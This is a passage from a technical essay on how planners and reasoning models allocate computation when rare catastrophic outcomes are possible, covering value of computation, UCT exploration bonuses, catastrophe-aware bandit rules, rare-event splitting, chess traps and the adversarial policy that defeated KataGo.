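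Their planner describes its uncertainty with normal distributions, or bell curves. A bell curve never quite reaches zero, so every simulation has some tiny chance of changing the choice, and the planner does not stop early. But a bell curve makes extreme results almost impossible. If A's results seem to vary by a few units around 10, a loss of 10,000 is thousands of standard deviations away, and the planner gives it practically no weight.

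### Learning how far to look ahead

*Learning to Select Computations* instead trains an agent to estimate VOC. Its algorithm, Bayesian metalevel policy search, takes a weighted average of three quantities: the one-step value of a computation, the value of perfect information about everything, and the value of perfect information about the facts that the computation concerns. It then subtracts a weighted cost. It tries different weights on many practice problems and keeps those with the best average result.

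In the two-expansion example, the one-step value is zero, but both values of perfect information are 4.505. If the agent weighted the one-step value and the value of perfect information equally, then subtracted the full cost of 1, it would value the first expansion at about 1.25 and run it.

The paper compares several policies on choices among two to five options and on planning through trees of up to six levels. Each policy's score is its average reward minus a penalty for computing, reported per level for trees.

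| Policy | Choosing among options | Planning in trees |
|---|---|---|
| One-step VOC | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Blinkered (adapted for trees) | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Learned weights | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Optimal | 0.660 | too slow to compute for larger trees |

The learned weights outperformed one-step VOC by a wider margin in taller trees, as one would expect if more of the useful findings there were several steps away.

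The right weights depend on the problem, though. In a simpler task about when to stop gathering evidence, the weights that best matched exact VOC favored perfect information over the one-step value when each computation cost 0.001, but gave perfect information no weight when the cost was 0.1 or more. An agent that used those latter weights in the two-expansion example would again miss the hazard. Budd and colleagues' robot planner also learns when to stop planning from practice problems, to minimize the average cost across them. Neither system could learn from a disaster that never occurred in its practice problems.

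The tornado problem is the paper's only test with an uncommon but serious error. The agent had 24 hours to run simulations for 10 or 30 cities, and the learned weights led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations equally among the cities. The paper does not compare the learned weights with one-step VOC on this problem, so it doesn't show how much harm looking only one step ahead would do. A 10% chance of an error 20 times as bad as taking the precaution is also a far milder risk than a 1 in 2,000 chance of ruin.

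### Language models that ration their reasoning

Researchers have applied the same idea to language models, which can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In 2024 De Sabbata and colleagues trained models with a reward based on VOC. As *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes it, the reward for a piece of reasoning $z$ about a question $x$ with correct answer $y$ is

$$\log p(y \mid z, x) - \log p(y \mid x) - \gamma\,\ell(z)$$

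The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability the model gives the correct answer. The last term is a penalty of $\gamma$ for each of the $\ell(z)$ tokens, or fragments of text, in the reasoning. The models learned to reason briefly about easy problems and at length about hard ones.

This reward covers the whole chain of reasoning, so it can credit an early step that helps only later. But it does not depend on how much a wrong answer would matter. For a model with accurate probabilities, the average gain is the information the reasoning provides about the answer. In Tuisov's example, this measure ranked looking up the coin toss above looking up the rare condition.

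Later work has mostly aimed to save tokens without losing accuracy. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) trained models to use fewer tokens on easier mathematics problems while staying accurate on harder ones. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025), a survey, describes several training methods that reward a model for keeping to a target length or a token budget. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to begin each answer by choosing no reasoning, brief reasoning or long reasoning. The model stayed close to its original accuracy in mathematics.

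Some of the 2026 work looks beyond the next step. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) sets out a stopping rule that compares answering now with reasoning for one more step and then continuing optimally, as full VOC requires. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that explicitly decides which work is worth doing and builds on earlier results. The agent improved on direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks and three frontier models. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) studies a costly action that gives the learner a new family of hypotheses and pays off over all the remaining rounds. An agent whose model omits a disaster would need something like this action, but one-step VOC would count only its immediate benefit.

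*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give more thought to questions that matter more. Seven models took exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with one token budget for the whole exam. Each question showed its value, from 1 to 15 points, and the models could answer in any order. Five of the models were open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other two were versions of DeepSeek-V4.

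The models mostly worked through the questions in order and spent less on the later ones. The correlation between a question's value and the tokens spent on it was 0.00, 0.04 and 0.11 for the three exam lengths, where 1 would mean that the models always spent more on more valuable questions. On the longest exams, the open-weight models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions. When asked to plan their effort, the models spread it more evenly but didn't direct it towards the valuable questions. This is a more basic failure than looking only one step ahead, since even a one-step estimate of the value of computation depends on the stakes.

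None of these language-model studies appears to have tested errors that are both rare and severe. Even in Fan and colleagues' exams, the models could see every question's value, and the worst mistake lost 15 points. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes randomly assigning the same model different reasoning budgets on the same question and measuring how its chance of a correct answer changes. Adding a few questions with very large penalties for wrong answers could show how much additional reasoning reduces the most severe errors.

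## Exploration bonuses and disasters that happen by chance

Most planners that learn from simulated futures never calculate VOC. They choose each rollout with UCT, which gives each action an exploration bonus that shrinks as the planner tries that action more often, so a neglected action eventually gets another rollout. The bonus keeps the planner from giving up on an action too soon, but it is much less useful for finding a disaster that follows an action only by chance.

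### Where the bonus comes from

Suppose a planner has run $N$ rollouts through some state, and $n$ of them took action $a$, with an average result of $\hat{Q}(a)$. Let $R$ be the reward range, which is the difference between the best and worst possible results. Hoeffding's inequality says that the true value of $a$ exceeds its average by $d$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nd^2/R^2}$. Setting this probability equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $d$ gives

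$$d = R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The planner can demand more confidence as rollouts accumulate. If it sets $\delta = 1/N^4$, the optimistic estimate of the action's value becomes

$$U(a) = \hat{Q}(a) + R\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}$$

The second term is the exploration bonus. At each state, the planner follows the action with the highest $U$ until it reaches the edge of the tree. For a single choice among slot machines, this rule is called UCB1 and comes from *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002). In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, Kocsis and Szepesvári applied the rule throughout a tree and proved that the resulting planner finds the best action if it runs long enough.

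For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, action A has averaged 0.6 over 100 rollouts, and action B has averaged 0.5 over 20. The bonuses are 0.31 for A and 0.69 for B. Adding each bonus to its average gives 0.91 for A and 1.19 for B, so the planner tries B next even though A has the higher average.

Tuisov shows how to get from full VOC to this rule through a chain of approximations:

1. Ignore the later computations that a rollout makes possible, which leaves one-step VOC.
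2. Stop calculating whether the rollout could change the agent's next action. At each state along the path, consider only whether it could change which branch looks best there.
3. Replace the expected gain from such a change with an optimistic estimate of each branch's value.
4. Apply the same rule at every state from the root down.

The resulting bonus takes little computation, but it leaves out most of what VOC measures. It depends only on the reward range and two counts of rollouts, not on how much the actions at the root differ in value or whether a discovery deep in the tree would affect the choice there. An action that might kill the agent therefore gets the same bonus as a harmless one that the planner has tried equally often.

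The optimism in the third step is also poorly suited to finding disasters, because the bonus represents the possibility that an action is better than it looks, when a hidden disaster would make it worse. By contrast, VOC includes the value of finding out that the favourite is bad. UCT sends many rollouts to the favourite, but only because its average is high.

Tolpin and Shimony agree with Hay and colleagues that a planner, unlike a gambler, doesn't need to minimize cumulative regret, the total value lost over all trials. For simple regret, the best guarantee they could cite for UCB1 improves much more slowly with the number of trials than the guarantee for trying every action equally often. In practice, UCB1 still seemed to beat equal sampling. A rule simpler than their VOC estimate also beat UCT on random trees. This rule gives half the rollouts to whichever first action currently looks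 best and divides the rest equally among the others.

### Choosing the action but not the outcome

A tree of possible futures branches because the agent can choose different actions and because the same action can have different outcomes. In ordinary UCT, the exploration bonus affects only which action the planner picks. The model then draws the outcome at its natural probability.

In the hazard example, a bonus can make the planner try A more often. But even when the hazard is present, each trial of A has only a 0.01 chance of showing the loss of 10,000, regardless of the size of the bonus.

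The bonus is more useful when a disaster depends on the agent's own later choices. If A is dangerous only when the agent then takes a shortcut, a planner that rarely tries the shortcut will rarely see the danger, but the bonus will eventually make it try the shortcut.

Some planners do let the bonus affect chance outcomes. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ashok, Brázdil and colleagues, 2018) presents one for calculating the highest probability with which a system could reach a given state, such as a failure. In the paper's example, a communication protocol sends messages that very rarely fail. Three failures in a row lead to the failure state, and any success returns the protocol to the start, so an ordinary simulation can run for a very long time before it reaches the failure state. The paper's planner adds every possible outcome to the tree,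 however unlikely, and uses the bonus to choose among outcomes as well as actions. It adds the failure state after three rounds.

A plain average over such rollouts would greatly exaggerate the risk, because the planner visits rare outcomes too often. Ashok and colleagues avoid this by using the true transition probabilities to calculate lower and upper bounds on each state's value. They tested a model with about 23.8 million states that combined a wireless network model with a protocol of this kind, and their best method finished in 2.25 seconds. A rival method that used only simulation did not finish in ten minutes, and the standard exact method also failed. They had to set the bonus unusually high, and lower settings were slower.

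This approach needs a model that lists the possible outcomes with their probabilities. With such a list, the planner in the hazard example would find the loss almost at once. Many simulators produce only one outcome at a time, and a planner that uses one can find the disaster only when the simulator happens to produce it.

### How often forward sampling misses a disaster

If an event has probability $p$ in each rollout, the chance that $n$ independent rollouts all miss it is

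$$(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, the chance of a miss is 37%, which is higher than many people would expect. To cut it to 5%, the planner needs about $3/p$ rollouts, or 299 when $p = 0.01$ and 5,990 when $p = 1/2{,}000$.

Here $n$ counts only the rollouts that reach the place where the disaster can happen. Suppose a planner divides 10,000 rollouts equally among ten first actions and then among ten second actions, so that each pair of actions gets 100 rollouts. If one pair carries a 1% risk of disaster, there is still a 37% chance that none of its 100 rollouts includes the disaster.

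Missing the disaster also distorts the average. When the hazard is present, A is really worth −90.1. The planner's estimate depends on how many losses happen to come up:

| Losses seen | Chance in 20 rollouts | Average result | Chance in 100 rollouts | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 10 | 36.6% | 10 |
| One | 16.5% | −490.5 | 37.0% | −90.1 |
| Two | 1.6% | −991 | 18.5% | −190.2 |
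| Three or more | 0.1% | −1,491.5 or lower | 7.9% | −290.3 or lower |

With 20 rollouts, the estimate is too high about four times in five and far too low the rest of the time. These errors balance over many repetitions, so the method is statistically unbiased, but the agent bases its choice on one estimate. It will therefore usually choose A and expose itself to the hazard.

A planner can also do badly by making the opposite error, rejecting a good action because of one unlucky result. Suppose A's chance of the loss is only 1 in 2,000, which makes A worth 4.995 and the better choice. If one loss comes up in the first 100 rollouts, A's average falls to −90.1, and the planner needs about 900 more rollouts of A without a loss to bring it back above zero. It may never run them, because A now looks much worse than B. A larger bonus helps by sending the planner back to A.

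### How large the bonus has to be

The derivation of UCT assumes that the designer knows the reward range. If almost every result lies between 0 and 10 but a loss of 10,000 is possible, the range is 10,010, and the exploration bonus grows in proportion.

A wide range makes it slow to tell two actions apart. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between their true values. To get each average within half the gap, with at most a 5% chance of error in a given direction, Hoeffding's inequality requires

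$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{R}{\Delta}\right)^2 \ln 20$$

rollouts of each action. The number grows with the square of the range divided by the gap. With a range of 10,010 and a gap of 90.1, it is about 74,000. With a range of 100 and the same gap, it is eight.

The formal guarantee for UCB1 has the same weakness. For $K$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi's slides *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* give an upper bound of $(8K/\Delta)\ln n + 5K$ on cumulative regret after $n$ trials. Rescaling the hazard example to this range shrinks the gap $\Delta$ to 0.009. For about the first 3 million trials, the bound is then higher than the regret of an agent that always chooses the wrong action.

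These figures are worst cases. In the hazard example, one loss in the first 1,000 rollouts is enough to put A's average below B's, so 299 rollouts of A would usually lead to the right choice. A designer who used Hoeffding's inequality to set the number of rollouts would run far more than this problem needs.

A larger bonus can even make the planner more likely to miss the disaster. Suppose the hazard is present and the planner has 200 rollouts. If the designer sets the range to 10, based on the ordinary results, then as long as no loss appears, the planner uses about 193 rollouts on A, which looks best, and 7 on B. The chance of missing the loss is 14%. If the designer correctly sets the range to 10,010, the bonus outweighs the difference between the averages and the planner divides its rollouts equally. The chance of a miss rises to 37%, because A gets only 100 rollouts and the rest go to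 B, which has no rare loss to find.

In many planning problems, nobody knows the range in advance. Wissow and Asai (2023), in *Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning*, point out that UCB1 also assumes the same range for every action, although some parts of a tree can vary much more than others. An earlier planner rescaled each set of alternatives by the highest and lowest averages among them. Wissow and Asai show that this is equivalent to using UCB1 with a single estimated range for the whole set. If one branch contains a rare disaster, that estimate will be too small before the search finds the disaster and too large for the other branches afterwards.

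### Bonuses that use the variance

A designer can instead base the bonus on how much each action's results have varied. One such rule, UCB-V, gives each action the score

$$\hat{Q}(a) + \hat{\sigma}(a)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}} + \frac{3R\ln N}{n}$$

where $\hat{\sigma}(a)$ is the standard deviation of the results so far. The range still appears, but only in the last term, which shrinks faster than the bonus in UCT.

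Rare losses suit this formula in one respect. When the hazard is present, the true standard deviation of A is about 996, or a tenth of the range, so the middle term needs only about a hundredth as many rollouts as the UCT bonus to shrink to a given size. *Exploration-exploitation tradeoff using variance estimates in multi-armed bandits* (Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári, 2009) proved that variance estimates give a major advantage when the results of the worse actions vary little.

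But the planner has to estimate the standard deviation from the same rollouts. If A has yielded 10 a hundred times in a row, its estimated standard deviation is zero, and so is the middle term. Only the last term still allows for a loss, and only if the designer has already included that loss in the range. Wissow and Asai's own rule, UCB1-Normal2, leaves out the range and adds $\hat{\sigma}(a)\sqrt{2\ln N}$, so it would give A no bonus until the first loss appeared.

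UCB1-Normal2 did well on the problems it was designed for. Wissow and Asai tested it on 772 planning problems, with a limit of 10,000 evaluated states per problem. With a common method of estimating the distance to the goal, it solved about 582 problems, compared with 412 for UCB1 and 317 for UCB-V at their standard settings. A simple search that always expanded the most promising state solved 538. In these problems every action has a single known result, so no disaster can happen by chance, and high variance suggests that a branch may contain an unusually good state.

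Newer tests also favour variance-based rules, on problems with mild losses. Wolf (2025), in *A Framework for Fair Evaluation of Variance-Aware Bandit Algorithms*, compared eight rules over a million trials each, using pairs of actions that succeeded between 80% and 90% of the time. When the success rates were 89% and 89.5%, UCB1 had a cumulative regret of 1,173, compared with 368 for UCB-V and 226 for a related rule, UCB-Tuned. Trying both actions for a well-chosen period and then committing to the better one did best, with 171, but a designer would rarely know how long that period should be.

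Wolf suggests that variance-based rules are attractive where risk matters because they are steady. The experiment gives little support for using them against rare disasters, because the worst result of any trial was a reward of 0, which came up at least one time in ten.

In *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Weichart (2025) added variance estimates to the selection rule of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero multiplies the exploration bonus by a neural network's prior estimate of how promising each action is. Weichart's versions matched or beat the originals on bandit problems, artificial trees and simplified Atari games, with no measurable increase in computing time. They still multiply the bonus by the prior, so an action with a low prior gets a smaller bonus however much its results vary. Weichart did not test them on rare,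 severe losses.

Audibert and colleagues also found a problem that better variance estimates don't remove. For every rule in this family, the chance of an unusually bad run falls only slowly as the number of trials grows, unless the best action always gives a higher reward than the runner-up's average. This exception doesn't cover an action that is best on average but occasionally brings a large loss. They concluded that rules in this family might not suit a risk-averse decision maker.

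### Tests with catastrophic losses

Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer (2017) tested the problem directly in *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events*. They write the bonus as $c\sqrt{\ln N/n}$, where the exploration constant $c$ is adjustable. The planner needs a large constant when a catastrophe is possible, but a large constant wastes rollouts in parts of the tree where no catastrophe can happen.

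Kim and colleagues' first experiment was a choice between two slot machines. In the easy version, the first paid about −30 and the second about −70. In the hard version, each machine had a 10% chance of paying −1,000 instead, which lowered their average payouts to −127 and −163. They picked a constant of 50 for the easy version and 400 for the hard one, and averaged the results of a thousand simulations of 10,000 plays each.

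Each constant worked badly in the version it wasn't meant for. In the hard version, the constant of 50 led to the better machine only about 60% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

This follows from the formula. If the first play of the better machine pays −1,000 and the constant is 50, the machine's bonus is only about 152 even after 10,000 plays, so its score is about −848. The other machine averages about −163, so the planner never goes back. With a constant of 400, it would go back after about 170 plays. The planner went wrong because it gave too much weight to an early loss. The catastrophe was neither hidden nor especially rare, and both machines carried the same risk.

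Kim and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, adaptive UCB, runs two copies of UCB1, one with a small constant and one with a large one. It keeps a probability distribution over each copy's average reward. Before each play, it draws one value from each distribution and lets the copy with the higher value choose the machine. It then updates that copy's distribution with the result.

Adaptive UCB performed almost as well as the better of its two copies in both the easy and the hard versions. In a third version, only the better machine could return −1,000, with a probability of 1%. Adaptive UCB beat both of its copies in this version, and even UCB1 with the best single constant that an optimization program could find. Kim and colleagues explain that the right constant depended on when the loss happened to occur, and adaptive UCB could switch constants during a run.

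The second remedy modifies Thompson sampling, a method that keeps a probability distribution for each action's value, draws one value from each, and takes the action with the highest draw. Kim and colleagues' version divides the rewards into two groups, ordinary results and catastrophes. For each action, it draws an average reward for each group and the share of results in that group, then combines them into one value. A single catastrophe therefore doesn't distort the estimate of ordinary results.

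Over a wide range of settings, with catastrophe probabilities from 0 to 10%, adaptive UCB beat both UCB1 and ordinary Thompson sampling in 73% of cases, and the mixture version beat both in 78%. When only one machine could return −1,000, UCB1 with a small constant was often slightly better, because the choice was obvious.

Both remedies rely on knowing roughly how bad the catastrophe is. The designer chooses the large constant to match it, and the mixture model starts with −1,000 as its estimate for the catastrophic group. Neither remedy makes a catastrophe come up more often when the planner tries a given action. The mixture model also gives so little weight to its initial estimate of the catastrophe rate that 100 ordinary results lower it to about 1 in 10,000 plays. If the true rate were 1 in 100, the model would have a 37% chance of arriving at that false estimate.

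Kim and colleagues then tested the rules inside UCT on a problem called MineField. A rover crosses a 7-by-5 grid, moving only up or right, without knowing where the mines are. About 10% of the squares hold a mine, which explodes with a probability of up to 10%. An explosion carries a penalty of 10,000, while the average penalty for an ordinary move is between about 10 and 110.

Across 100 random grids, UCT with a constant of 100 stayed far from the best possible result even with the most computing time. With a constant of 10,000, it eventually did about as well as the new rules. Adaptive UCB and the mixture version did best when computing time was short. Adaptive UCB again beat the best single constant, because it could use a large constant near mines and a small one elsewhere.

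### Splitting the paths that come close

The third method in the paper does change how often the planner sees a catastrophe. Splitting comes from rare-event simulation, a field that estimates the probability of events too unusual to wait for. It works as follows:

1. The designer defines one or more levels by how close a simulated path has come to the catastrophe.
2. The planner runs a rollout in the normal way.
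3. If the path reaches a level, the planner makes several copies of it and continues each from that point with new random outcomes.
4. If a copy reaches the next level, the planner copies it again. Otherwise the copy runs to its end without further copying.
5. The planner averages the results of the copies and passes that average back up the tree, so that the original path doesn't count more than once.

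Suppose a path has a 10% chance of entering a danger zone and, once inside, a 10% chance of disaster, so the overall probability of catastrophe is 1%. In 100 ordinary rollouts, about ten enter the zone and one ends in disaster. If the planner makes ten copies of each path that enters the zone, it simulates about 100 passages through it, and about ten end in disaster. This takes roughly 90 extra partial rollouts and lowers the chance of simulating no disasters from 37% to about 0.1%. Each disaster counts as a tenth of a rollout, so the average is still correct.

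Kim and colleagues tried splitting on a problem with five unmanned aircraft in an area about 5,000 feet square. One aircraft loses its GPS signal and has only a rough estimate of its own position. It can continue along its route or divert to a landing base. It gains 100 for each planned waypoint it passes, and loses 0.5 for each time step it flies and 10,000 if it comes too close to another aircraft. The problem is a POMDP, a decision model in which the agent doesn't see the full state of the world.

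They set levels at 500 and 200 feet from another aircraft and made two copies at each. The first column of results compares each rule without splitting to the average of all six. The second gives each rule's improvement with splitting.

| Selection rule | Return compared with the average | Improvement from splitting |
|---|---|---|
| UCT, constant 100 | −72% | 7.5% |
| UCT, constant 10,000 | +17% | 7.6% |
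| UCT, best single constant | +18% | not reported |
| Thompson sampling | −15% | 2.5% |
| Adaptive UCB | +24% | 16.4% |
| Thompson sampling with mixture | +28% | 12.2% |

Splitting improved every rule Kim and colleagues tried it with and changed the computing time by less than 10%. The improvements are small compared with the difference between a constant of 100 and one of 10,000. They report total returns but not the number of near-collisions, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from greater safety and how much from reaching more waypoints.

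They acknowledge that they have no theoretical bound on how much adaptive UCB loses while it learns which constant to use. They also found that splitting is sensitive to the choice of levels and the number of copies. They set both by trial and error, and suggest that a future version could adjust them during the simulation.

Splitting also requires a catastrophe that develops in stages. Aircraft get closer before they collide, so a simulated path can pass through separations of 500 feet and then 200 feet. In the hazard example, A leads to the loss in a single random step, so there are no paths that come close to the loss for the planner to copy.

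## Traps in game trees, where an opponent chooses the disaster

In the hazard example the loss happens by chance, but in a game, an opponent who sees a winning reply will play it. That reply may be almost certain in the real game even if it appears in only a small share of simulated games.

Suppose a player must choose between two moves, valued from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). After move A, the opponent has 30 replies. Twenty-nine leave the player with a value of 0.5, and the other wins the game for the opponent. Move B is worth 0.3 whatever the opponent does. If a planner picks the replies at random, A averages 0.45 and looks better than B. But A is worth −1 against an opponent who finds the winning reply.

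Chess programs traditionally use minimax search, which examines every line of play to a fixed depth and assumes that each side makes its best move. Once minimax finds the opponent's winning reply to A, A's value drops to −1, however many harmless replies there are. UCT instead averages the results of its rollouts, and rollouts through the weaker replies keep A's average up at first. The simulated opponent follows the same selection rule with the signs reversed, so it gradually settles on the winning reply and the average falls towards −1.

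### Shallow traps in chess

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, measured how much this matters in chess. They call a player "at risk" if one of the available moves would give the opponent a $k$-move strategy that wins whatever the player does. The position after that move is a level-$k$ trap. A minimax search that looks $k + 1$ moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, always detects it.

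They searched 200 grandmaster games and 200 partly random ones, at several points in each, for traps of level 7 or lower. After 47 moves, counting both sides, about 12% of the grandmaster positions and as many as 15% of the partly random ones contained a trap. Traps are therefore fairly common in chess, even though each one depends on a sequence of replies that random play would seldom produce. In Go, where players win by surrounding territory, such sudden endings are very unlikely.

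Ramanujan and colleagues then let UCT examine as many positions as minimax needed to find the trap. The table shows UCT's estimates for one board at each level. The correct value of the trap move is close to −1.

| Trap level | UCT's favourite move | Trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT scored the trap, a move that loses by force, below its highest-scoring move on all four boards, but the difference was only 0.01 or less at levels 5 and 7.

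More computing time didn't reliably fix this. Ramanujan and colleagues started UCT inside the trap, so that every rollout passed through it, and let it examine ten times as many positions as minimax needed. The estimate soon fell to −1 for the level-3 trap, but generally stayed above −0.15 for the deeper traps, although some runs found the level-7 win. In the level-5 trap, UCT spent nearly 70% of its time on positions more than five moves deep, beyond the point where the opponent could have won.

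UCT can beat minimax in some settings, though. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman matched the two without giving either any chess knowledge, and UCT scored between 74% and 96%. When both could use the position-scoring formula from the program GNU Chess, UCT with 50,000 rollouts was only about as strong as minimax looking two moves ahead.

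The same paper looks at soft traps, which give the opponent a large advantage instead of a forced win. Of 50 grandmaster games, 52% had at least one position where searches two and eight moves deep disagreed substantially about the value of the best move. When both players in each rollout looked two moves ahead instead of moving at random, the ranking of moves on a typical grandmaster board closely matched that of the eight-move search. A competent simulated opponent makes the damaging reply appear more often in the rollouts.

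Averaging also makes early mistakes slow to correct. On artificial trees where the losing first move had better average results than the winning one, UCT's speed depended on its first few samples. When the player's win was near the root and the opponent's win was far down, UCT needed about 560 rollouts to settle on the winning move if those samples favored it, and about 3,800 if they didn't.

### A tree on which UCT takes longer than exponential time

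In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2014) built a tree that shows how long UCT can take in the worst case. The tree is a chain of $D$ junctions, and at each one the planner can either exit and collect a reward or continue. With ten junctions, the exit rewards fall from 0.9 to 0 in steps of 0.1, and the reward at the far end is 1. Continuing therefore looks like a mistake until the planner reaches the end.

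Let $m_{d-1}$ be the number of rollouts that have reached a junction and $m_d$ the number that went on past it. Before the planner has seen the far end, going on has an average at least $1/D$ below the exit's reward. UCT goes on only if the exploration bonus makes up that difference:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m_{d-1}}{m_d}} \ge \frac{1}{D} \quad\Rightarrow\quad m_{d-1} \ge e^{\,m_d/(2D^2)}$$

The number of rollouts needed at one junction is thus exponential in the number needed at the next. Repeating this step from the far end of the tree back to the root nests one exponential inside another, and the number of layers grows with the depth of the tree. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the original proof for rewards between 0 and 1, and the corrected result has slightly fewer layers.

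This tree has one decision maker and hides a good outcome, but an opponent's winning line can have the same structure. Suppose that after move A the player's moves are all forced, and at each junction the opponent can either take a modest gain or continue towards a line that ruins the player. The planner's simulated opponent then has to search the same kind of chain. The size of the loss doesn't affect UCT's choices until it first reaches the end of the chain, so with the same bonus, UCT takes just as long to find a ruinous loss as a slight one.

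The planner's own choices usually limit how well hidden such a line can be in a game. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, point out that a winning strategy in their two-player games must answer every counter-move, so it includes a vast number of winning end points. These games therefore can't have a single hidden winning end point like the one in Coquelin and Munos's tree.

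Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, dealt with a related problem. They showed that the original proof that UCT finds the best action was incomplete. It treated the results at each junction as if they settled down like independent samples, but those results depend on choices the planner is still learning to make further down. Their correction replaces the logarithm in the bonus with a power of the number of rollouts. For a state with $N$ rollouts, $n$ of which took the action, the bonus becomes proportional to

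$$\frac{N^{1/4}}{n^{1/2}}$$

After 100 million rollouts, $N^{1/4}$ is 100, while the corresponding term in UCT, $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, is about 6, so a search using the larger term retries neglected actions much sooner. Shah and colleagues proved that the error at the root shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ total rollouts, apart from a reduced share of any error in the starting estimates at the leaves. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes that Cömer and colleagues extended the analysis in 2025 to actions with random results.

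This guarantees that the planner eventually gets there, but not how soon. Coquelin and Munos had tried a bonus of the same form on their tree and found that the time needed was still doubly exponential in the depth. For 25 junctions, Orseau and Munos put the time at more than $10^{100}$ rollouts, whereas checking every branch of a full tree of that depth would take about 34 million steps. They proved a similar bound for the selection rule in AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

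These bounds assume that the planner keeps returning to lines it has already finished. Orseau and Munos note that when outcomes are certain, a planner could avoid the delay by never visiting an end point twice. Coquelin and Munos proposed a much larger bonus near the root, which limits the delay to a single exponential. But the planner then samples almost evenly there for a long time, even when one branch is plainly better.

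### When more search makes the choice worse

Nguyen and Ramanujan found games in which UCT chose worse moves the longer it searched. Researchers first noticed this problem, called lookahead pathology, in minimax search in the 1980s.

Every position in their artificial games is a win for one side. When the side to move is winning, at least one move keeps the win, and each other move gives the win to the opponent with a probability called the critical rate. At a rate of 0 no move is a mistake, and at a rate of 1 only one move is safe. To check whether real games are similar, they used the chess program Stockfish to evaluate sampled positions. In about 40–50% of these positions, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed the winner.

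They generated 500 games for each setting and ran UCT with between 10 and 100,000 rollouts. At a critical rate of 1, accuracy fell with more search in every setting they tried. At 0.9, it fell mainly when there were many moves to choose from and UCT explored widely. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

Averaging explains part of this. Take a game with two moves per turn and a critical rate of 1, and consider the share of positions that are wins for the player:

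| Moves after the player's choice | Winning share after the right move | Winning share after the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| 7 | 67.2% | 66.4% |

The deeper positions hardly differ between the two branches, so including their values in the average makes the moves harder to tell apart. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that UCT with a large enough exploration bonus has this problem even if it evaluates every position perfectly. Increasing the bonus, the obvious fix for the problem in Coquelin and Munos's tree, can therefore make UCT worse at choosing moves.

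Minimax also got worse with more search in these games when the critical rate was 0.7 or above, so averaging can't be the whole cause of the decline. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether UCT shows the same decline in real applications.

### AlphaGo's lost game and KataGo's blind spot

AlphaGo combined tree search with neural networks that suggested moves and judged positions. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*). AlphaGo lost game 4 after Lee's unexpected move 78. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said at the time that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply, move 79. Its network then estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and the estimate fell sharply only around move 87. According to press accounts, AlphaGo had estimated the probability of a human playing move 78 at about one in 10,000.

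A prior that low can keep a move out of the search. AlphaGo's rule gives an untried move a bonus of $cP\sqrt{N}$, where $P$ is the network's prior for the move, $N$ is the number of rollouts through the position and $c$ is a constant. If $c$ is 2 and the move's estimated value is 0.1 below the favourite's, a prior of one in 10,000 delays its first rollout until about 250,000 others have passed through the position. With a prior of one in ten, the planner would try it almost at once. The published figures don't show whether AlphaGo's search skipped Lee's move or examined it and misjudged the result.

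There is much fuller evidence on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. The opponent, which loses to human amateurs, lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring.

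The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. It won 82% at a million positions and still won 72% at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two figures come from 50 games each. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's network estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help.

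Here the search explored the right part of the board, but the network assigned the wrong values to the positions the search reached. More search helped somewhat, presumably because it sometimes reached the capture itself, where the loss is obvious.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from such positions. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against an updated network that examined only 32 positions per move. After further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the same network examining 4,096 positions per move.

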